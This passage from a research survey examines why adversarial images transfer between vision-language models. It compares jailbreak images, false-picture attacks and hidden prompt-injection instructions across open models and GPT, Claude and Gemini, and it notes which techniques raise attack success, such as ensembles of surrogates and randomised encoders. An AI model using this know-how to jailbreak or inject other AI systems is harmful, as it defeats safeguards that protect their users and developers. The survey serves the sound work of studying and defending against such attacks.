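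The shared features may come from similar training. Nearly all the successful attacks use CLIP encoders as surrogates, and a victim model whose encoder also learned from captioned web pictures would probably respond to many of the same patterns. Learning the same concepts may matter more than learning from the same pictures. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* describes earlier experiments in which targeted attacks still worked between classifiers that shared no training images but sorted images into many of the same categories.

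Image jailbreaks did not transfer even between VLMs with the same vision encoder, so similar encoder training can't explain why instructions fail to transfer. An attack can affect other models by exploiting what their encoders have in common with the surrogate's. Encoder-level attacks have to do this, but output-level attacks can instead exploit quirks of the surrogate's connector and language model.

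Gupta and colleagues discuss the successful image attacks only in an appendix, where they note that some made meaningful changes to the picture, some produced generally toxic answers without making the model follow instructions, and some aimed at one particular output. Their theory concerns a single image that makes a model obey any request, which may be an especially fragile kind of attack. They say it is unclear which of these differences matters most for transfer.

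### Does similarity between models predict transfer?

If transfer depends on aligned vectors, measuring how similar two models are should predict whether they share a weakness. Most tests of this idea have used text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open language models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To measure the similarity of two models, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. However, jailbreaks also transferred strongly between some dissimilar models.

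Angell and colleagues then trained models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. This made the two models more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better from the imitator to the original. The experiment is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors, because imitation also changes how a model behaves. A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. This is presumably because natural language relies more on what models have in common.

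*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for an attacker choosing a surrogate. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar. Among models of the same family, the rank correlation between CKA and the success of transferred text attacks was 0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so attacks tended, if anything, to transfer less well between more similar models. An attacker who uses an open surrogate to target a closed assistant is usually working between families.

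Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. The success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral, the most vulnerable of the five models they defended, then fell from 36% to 1.1%. The training also pushed the models towards refusing, which could account for some of the improvement. Without that push and the other safeguards, the attacks still almost always failed, but the models' ordinary answers got worse.

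Prediction works better when the models are closely related. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal vectors of a public Llama 2 model to predict whether a text jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that was not used to train the predictor. The predictions were correct about 75% of the time.

These results don't directly test the theory about images. Text is an attack on the input, for which the theory doesn't require aligned vectors. CKA also can't detect the kind of difference that blocks transfer in the derivation. If the rows of X₁ and X₂ are two models' vectors for the same inputs, with the average vector subtracted, then

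CKA = ‖X₂ᵀX₁‖² / (‖X₁ᵀX₁‖ ‖X₂ᵀX₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating all of one model's vectors leaves this number unchanged, as Nie and colleagues point out, and the nearest-neighbour measure has the same blind spot. Gupta and colleagues found that some independent language models had a CKA of up to 0.99 but a cosine similarity near zero, which is what a rotation would produce. However, the formula they print omits the subtraction of the average vector, and without that step unrelated models can score close to 1.

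CKA has other limits as a predictor. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it can be misleading when models store several features in overlapping directions. CKA also gives only one number for each pair of models, but attacks can transfer better from model A to model B than from B to A. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found this asymmetry with images in systems that match pictures to text.

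The CKA evidence on false pictures is only suggestive. Nie and colleagues used CKA to compare two CLIP surrogates with the vision encoders of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5 on 1,000 captioned photographs. Similarity was not highest at the final layers, which is why O-Attack uses several late layers. But O-Attack differs from older attacks in other ways, so its success doesn't show that similarity was the cause.

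### Explanations that do not depend on geometry

Instructions might also fail because they ask more of the victim than false pictures do. Four explanations of this kind make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment to test it |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many possible output texts | Transfer falls steadily as the target text gets longer | Optimise for targets from one word to a full sentence, and measure the probability of each token on the victim |
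| Models differ in tokens and chat format | An image stops working on its own surrogate if the format changes | Keep the surrogate's weights and change only the format |
| The user's request competes with the instruction | Instructions transfer when the request leaves room for them | Show the same images with no request, a request for a caption and a narrow question |
| Models treat text in images as data | The victim reports the instruction but doesn't obey it | Score reporting and obeying separately, then give the same instruction in the user's message |

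The number of possible texts clearly matters for exact tool calls, where one wrong token can ruin a command. It can't be the whole explanation, because many answers would count as a successful jailbreak, and jailbreaks still transferred poorly. Seip and Hein's images only had to make an agent choose one product out of five, and they also failed on commercial models. In the closest thing to a direct test, Cui and colleagues found that rewarding the meaning of the answer instead of its exact words helped mainly when they also restricted the image. That restriction makes it harder to exploit features specific to the surrogate.

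Differences in tokens and chat format are a weaker explanation. Optimised text strings depend on tokens too, yet they transfer between language models from different families. Gupta and colleagues found that some successful strings made the exact target reply less likely while still producing a harmful answer in other words. Such strings seem to make the model more likely to comply in general, which doesn't depend on a particular sequence of tokens. For images, Chen's team saw no transfer even to larger versions of its surrogates, which probably use the same or very similar tokens and formats.

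An instruction in an image may fail to transfer because it competes with the user's request, an explanation that fits several of the successes. A false picture doesn't have to compete, because the victim model is still answering the user's question as well as it can. Liu and Lao had their clearest success when the user had asked for all the text in a screenshot, so printing a web address was a natural response. Ding's team hid sentences in pictures, and these worked best when they could pass for an answer to the question. But in a jailbreak the image supports the user's request, and those images mostly failed too.

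A model that treats text in images as data would describe a hidden instruction without following it. The low similarity scores for many of the captions in Ding's experiment are consistent with this. But this explanation can apply only if the victim model recognises an instruction in the image. An output-level attack optimises the surrogate's reply and needn't put anything into the image that another model would recognise as text.

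Chen tested legible instructions and optimised images with the same kinds of documents, user questions and exact tool calls. Legible text tuned on Claude sometimes produced the call on GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but the output-level images never did. The difficulty of the task, the competing request and the low authority of text in images therefore can't fully explain why the images failed. Differences in chat format or in how the models respond to pixels remain possible explanations.

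Most existing studies can't separate the effect of the attacker's goal from that of the method, because they usually pair false pictures with encoder-level optimisation and exact instructions with output-level optimisation. Yang's team compared the methods on a single goal, making Qwen2.5-VL answer as if it had been shown another picture. On one collection of photographs, matching CLIP vectors, an encoder-level method, succeeded at least twice as often as ordinary output-level attacks. This suggests that the method matters even when the goal is the same, though the comparison covers only one victim model. A fuller test would use output-level optimisation to plant a false caption, such as "a white phone", and show the images to the commercial models that encoder-level attacks already fool. If those images failed, the method would be the main obstacle. If they worked while images optimised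 for a tool call still failed, the goal would be the more likely obstacle.

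## Which differences between models block transfer?

The vision encoder has the clearest effect on transfer. Replacing or retraining it can stop an adversarial image from working, while a much larger language model gives little protection against false pictures. But few experiments change only one part of a model, and only the companies that make commercial assistants can do this with them.

### The vision encoder

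*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test. It compares versions of LLaVA that have the same language model but different vision encoders. Images optimised to spoil one version's answers also worked well on others with the same family of encoder, such as those based on CLIP. They had little effect on versions with a different family of encoder, even though the language model was the same.

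Schaeffer's jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, but jailbreaking a model is harder than spoiling its answer. Damaging the encoder's vectors is enough to spoil an answer, whereas a jailbreak also has to steer the language model.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* kept LLaVA as the victim and changed the surrogate encoder. Besides the share of captions that a judge found wrong, it reports how similar CLIP rated the captions to the original picture:

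| Surrogate encoder | Relation to LLaVA's encoder | Success rate | Caption's similarity to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | not reported | 0.315 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Same type | 55.4% | 0.297 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Smaller CLIP encoder | 36.6% | 0.310 |
| SigLIP | Also trained on captioned pictures | 34.2% | 0.312 |
| DINOv2 | Trained on pictures without captions | 19.6% | 0.316 |

The success rates are probably too high. The study's weakest attack scored 17.6% on LLaVA without lowering the similarity, so the judge may reject about that share of ordinary captions. If so, the DINOv2 images had almost no effect.

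The matching encoder did best, but it may simply be a better surrogate. The same study showed images optimised on ViT-L/14 to models with other encoders:

| Victim | Vision encoder | Success rate | Similarity, unaltered | Similarity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 0.319 | 0.190 |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% | 0.333 | 0.318 |
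| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own | 39.0% | 0.329 | 0.317 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% | 0.314 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% | 0.316 | 0.304 |

The similarity fell by nearly as much on BLIP-2 and InternVL3, whose encoders differ from the surrogate, as on LLaVA. On a simple classification task, the images raised InternVL3's error rate from 17% to 67% and LLaVA's from 7% to 65%. Testing every surrogate on every victim would show how much of ViT-L/14's advantage comes from matching the victim's encoder.

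OpenFlamingo was far more vulnerable than LLaVA, although both use the same type of encoder. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a version retrained for larger images, so the encoders' weights differ. OpenFlamingo is also a weaker model and misclassified 54% of the unaltered pictures.

A VLM can rely on different parts of a picture than CLIP does, even when they share an encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compared the fifth of each picture that mattered most to LLaVA with the fifth that mattered most to CLIP ViT-L/14. The overlap (the area in both selections divided by the area in either) was 0.112, and two random selections would overlap by about 0.11. Regions that CLIP linked to a caption of the picture matched LLaVA's better, at 0.223. Concentrating the perturbation on those regions raised the success rate from 49% to 55% on LLaVA and from 31% to 39% on Qwen2.5-VL.

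An attacker can also compensate for not knowing the victim's encoder. When optimised on one CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 17% of images, and doubling the perturbation budget raised this to at most about 20%. With three CLIP encoders and random changes to the image during optimisation, the success rate reached 80% at the original budget.

The size of the language model seems to matter much less. Jia and colleagues attacked two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which use the same type of encoder, with images altered to make the model see something else. The attack succeeded on 82.1% of images with the 7-billion-parameter version and 82.3% with the 72-billion-parameter one. The older M-Attack succeeded on 56.9% and 57.1%, respectively. Size may still matter for jailbreaks, which Cui and colleagues suggested after UltraBreak failed on larger commercial models.

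### The connector and the image's resolution

Some connectors pass on every change in the encoder's vectors. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, prove this for a connector that multiplies each vector by a matrix W. If the attack changes a vector by d, the language model's input changes by Wd, and

‖Wd‖ ≥ σ‖d‖,

where σ is the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. If σ is above zero, no change can disappear. The proof doesn't show that the change will have the effect the attacker wants, because the language model may respond to it differently or ignore it.

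A connector that compresses the image can discard changes made by a perturbation. For example, if it replaces two vectors with their average, a perturbation that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount has no effect. BLIP-2's connector, which reduces the image to 32 vectors, might therefore filter out some perturbations.

Liu and Lao thought they had seen this happen. BLIP-2's answers did not change in any of their 2,205 pairs, even though it was one of the surrogates. They suggest three possible causes:

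- AnyAttack's network, which turned each optimised image into a small perturbation, may have removed the part that affected BLIP-2.
- BLIP-2 accepts smaller images than the attack produced. Halving the width and height averages groups of four pixels, and the connector then compresses the result further.
- BLIP-2's gradients may have been too weak during the optimisation to compete with those of the other surrogates.

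Liu and Lao propose testing BLIP-2 on the first-stage image directly, without AnyAttack's network. If BLIP-2's answers changed, the network would be the cause. Otherwise, the cause could be either of the other two.

A simpler explanation is that BLIP-2 repeated the question whatever image it received, so its answers could not have shown an effect. The proposed test would be useless without prompts that make BLIP-2 describe the image.

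Other attacks on BLIP-2 have succeeded, so compressing an image to 32 vectors is evidently not a reliable defence. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, images optimised on BLIP-2 itself spoiled 84% of its captions with half of Liu and Lao's perturbation budget. Images optimised only on a CLIP encoder raised BLIP-2's classification error rate from 28% to 84%.

The evidence that connectors matter is stronger for jailbreaks. In Schaeffer's experiment, training the connector differently blocked their transfer completely. The effect of image resolution is harder to isolate because models that accept larger images usually have different encoders too.

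### Early fusion

Early-fusion models are harder to attack, even when the attacker has full access to their weights. In Chameleon, for example, the tokenizer picks each token from a fixed codebook. A tiny pixel change usually has no effect, and a slightly larger one can switch the token, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this by training a small network to imitate the tokenizer smoothly. One version of this shortcut produced the vectors that the language model receives. The other produced a probability for each possible token. They optimised a separate jailbreak image on Chameleon-7B for each of 80 harmful requests, with no limit on the changes:

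| Victim | No attack | Vector shortcut | Token shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, using the shortcut | 2.5% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Chameleon-7B, using its real tokenizer | 2.5% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Chameleon-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The increase on LLaVA-1.6 is one request out of 80. Images optimised over 20 other requests at once did no better on either of the new models.

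The images made with the vector shortcut are weak evidence about transfer, because they failed even on Chameleon-7B once it used its real tokenizer. The images made with the token shortcut are a fairer test, and they worked for nearly half the requests on Chameleon-7B but for none on the larger version.

Chameleon-30B was unusually hard to attack. It refused almost every request without an attack, and optimised text strings succeeded at most 6% of the time. The failure to transfer to LLaVA-1.6 is more informative because the best text string succeeded 41% of the time on that model.

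This still doesn't show that early fusion blocks transfer, because jailbreak images also fail to transfer between models with separate encoders. Rando and colleagues did not test false pictures, which have worked on both GPT-4o and Gemini. If those are early-fusion models, as Rando and colleagues describe them, early fusion doesn't stop false pictures.

### Fine-tuned versions of an open model

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model, so an attacker may have the original weights but not the company's version. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* tested jailbreak images in this situation. The researchers retrained different parts of Qwen2-VL-7B on 3,927 safety examples, then attacked the retrained versions with images optimised on the original model. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained a preset compliant phrase and no refusal.

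| Parts retrained | Ordinary image | Simulated Ensemble Attack | Added text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.7% | 15.0% |
| Language model | 43.1% | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| Language model and connector | 46.3% | 92.6% | 1.5% |
| Language model and encoder | 0.0% | 89.2% | 1.9% |
| All three | 0.0% | 86.5% | 1.9% |

Ordinary images failed completely whenever the encoder changed, and the two-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Retraining the connector made no clear difference. Fine-tuning starts from a finished connector and probably changes it only slightly, so this finding may not contradict Schaeffer's result.

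The new attack depends on randomly changing the encoder during optimisation. Without these changes, its success rate on the fully retrained model fell from 86.5% to 1.9%. The attack also adds a text instruction for how the model should begin its reply, and without that instruction the success rate was 17.7%.

In a second experiment, the fully retrained model had to continue unfinished passages when given the images without any added text. Toxic continuations rose from 15% without an attack to 58%, so the images have an effect of their own. Ordinary images without a perturbation limit lowered the share to 8%.

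The strict scoring rule may hide some transfer. The researchers also fine-tuned only the language model on general instructions, which made it less cautious: without any attack, it answered 45% of harmful requests. Adding an ordinary image perturbed within a budget of 16/255 raised this to 91%, although only 3.5% of replies contained the set phrase. The researchers attribute such answers to the general loss of safety, but that explains only the 45% answered without an attack. Testing an unperturbed image would show whether the perturbation caused the rest.

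A company's private fine-tuning is therefore weak protection if the original model is public. Seip and Hein's shopping images also support this, since they kept their full effect on two of three fine-tuned models. More extensive training may protect better. The largest fine-tuning set in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* had 205,000 examples, and commercial developers may use millions. That paper's attack also worked poorly on GPT-4o and even on Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the model it was optimised on.

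### Encoders trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, which includes adversarial images in an encoder's training, can make the encoder more robust. An ordinary CLIP encoder has almost no resistance to a direct attack. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a perturbation of 4/255 cut LLaVA-1.5's score on a standard captioning test from 121 to 13.

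*Double Visual Defense* (2025) gave LLaVA an adversarially trained encoder, then also used adversarial images while teaching the whole model to follow instructions. These are its scores on unaltered images and under the weaker of two attacks:

| Adversarial training | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8 | 59.6 |
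| Encoder and whole model, milder | 116.6 | 104.4 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| Encoder and whole model, stronger | 108.6 | 95.4 | 69.5 | 61.0 |

The first version lost almost nothing on ordinary pictures, where LLaVA-1.5 with its usual encoder scores about 121 on captions and 75 on questions. However, the first version's new encoder is also larger, which may hide some of the loss. The strongest training noticeably lowered scores on ordinary pictures and helped mainly against the stronger attack, where accuracy on questions was 52.4, compared with 41.1 for the first version.

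These robust encoders also seem to resist transferred images. *Robust-LLaVA* found little transfer from CLIP-based models to models with its own robust encoders. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) optimised images on LLaVA and tested them on OpenFlamingo, then did the reverse. Answers were on average 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points more accurate with its encoder than with FARE, an earlier robust encoder.

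These tests measured disruption with small perturbations, so they don't show whether such encoders would stop the false pictures that work on commercial models. Those attacks often allow perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the 4/255 limit in the test between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

Publishing a robust encoder could also help attackers. Mei and colleagues found that robust encoders made VLMs harder to fool, but that images optimised on those encoders transferred better to other models. A plausible reason is that a robust encoder responds less to many of the small image patterns an attacker would otherwise exploit, so the attacker has to alter features that other models also use.

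### GPT, Claude and Gemini

Claude models used to be the hardest to fool with adversarial images, but newer ones are not. The table compares the three model families on the same attacks. Scoring rules differ between studies, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Attack | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | False picture, M-Attack | GPT-4o: 95% | 2.0: 78% | 3.5 Sonnet: 29% |
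| Jia, Gao and colleagues | False picture, FOA-Attack | GPT-4.1: 77% | 2.0: 53% | 3.7: 16% |
| Li, Ren and Zhu | Jailbreak | GPT-4o: 17% | 1.5 Pro: 35% | 3.5 Sonnet: 30% |
| Ding and colleagues | Hidden sentence in a caption | GPT-5: 53% | 2.5: 81% | 4.5: 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real event judged fake | GPT-5.4: 68% | 3 Pro: 100% | Opus 4.6: 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unsafe medicine judged safe | GPT-5.4: 5 of 5 | 3.1 Pro: 0 of 5 | Opus 4.6: 5 of 5 |
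| Yuan and colleagues | False picture, FRA-Attack | GPT-5.4: 45% | 3 Flash: 51% | Opus 4.6: 77% |
| Nie and colleagues | False picture, O-Attack | GPT-5.4: 77% | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 81% | Sonnet 4.6: 82% |
| Jia and colleagues | False picture, IAU-FOA | GPT-5.6: 56–61% | 3.7 Flash: 81% | Opus 5: 76% |

Claude was the most resistant in four of the nine rows. GPT was the most resistant in the last three, though its lead in Nie's test was too small to mean much.

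The gap between companies also depends on the attack. Jia and colleagues tried several methods on the same images and the same two models from each company. M-Attack succeeded on an average of 48% of images with Claude, 31% with Gemini and 25% with GPT. With IAU-FOA, the averages were 78%, 78% and 68%. A low success rate for one attack may therefore reflect the attack rather than the model's robustness.

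Several differences between the companies' systems could explain these rankings, and the published results do not identify one as the cause.

A change of vision encoder could explain why Claude's position shifted between generations. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 was the least likely to call real events fake but the most likely to accept FRA-Attack's false pictures. Those two tests also differed in perturbation budget, target and question.

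Companies may also resize, compress or filter uploads differently. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, JPEG compression cut the success rate of a single-surrogate attack on GPT-4o from 16.6% to 8.4%. Ordinary processing could therefore produce a large gap in success rates between two assistants, especially for weak attacks. Outsiders could test for this by uploading the same altered picture at several sizes and compression levels.

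Training against prompt injection might explain Claude's 7% in Ding's test, where the image contained a hidden sentence. It is less likely to explain Claude 3.5's resistance to false pictures, because those contain no instruction for the model to ignore.

Refusals can also lower an attack's success rate without the model perceiving the image any more accurately. Zhang's celebrity experiment excluded Claude and GPT because of refusals. Refusals also directly affect jailbreak scores, but they are unlikely to explain differences in captions of harmless photographs. Asking a model to describe an altered image before asking it to act on the image would help distinguish refusals from correct perception.
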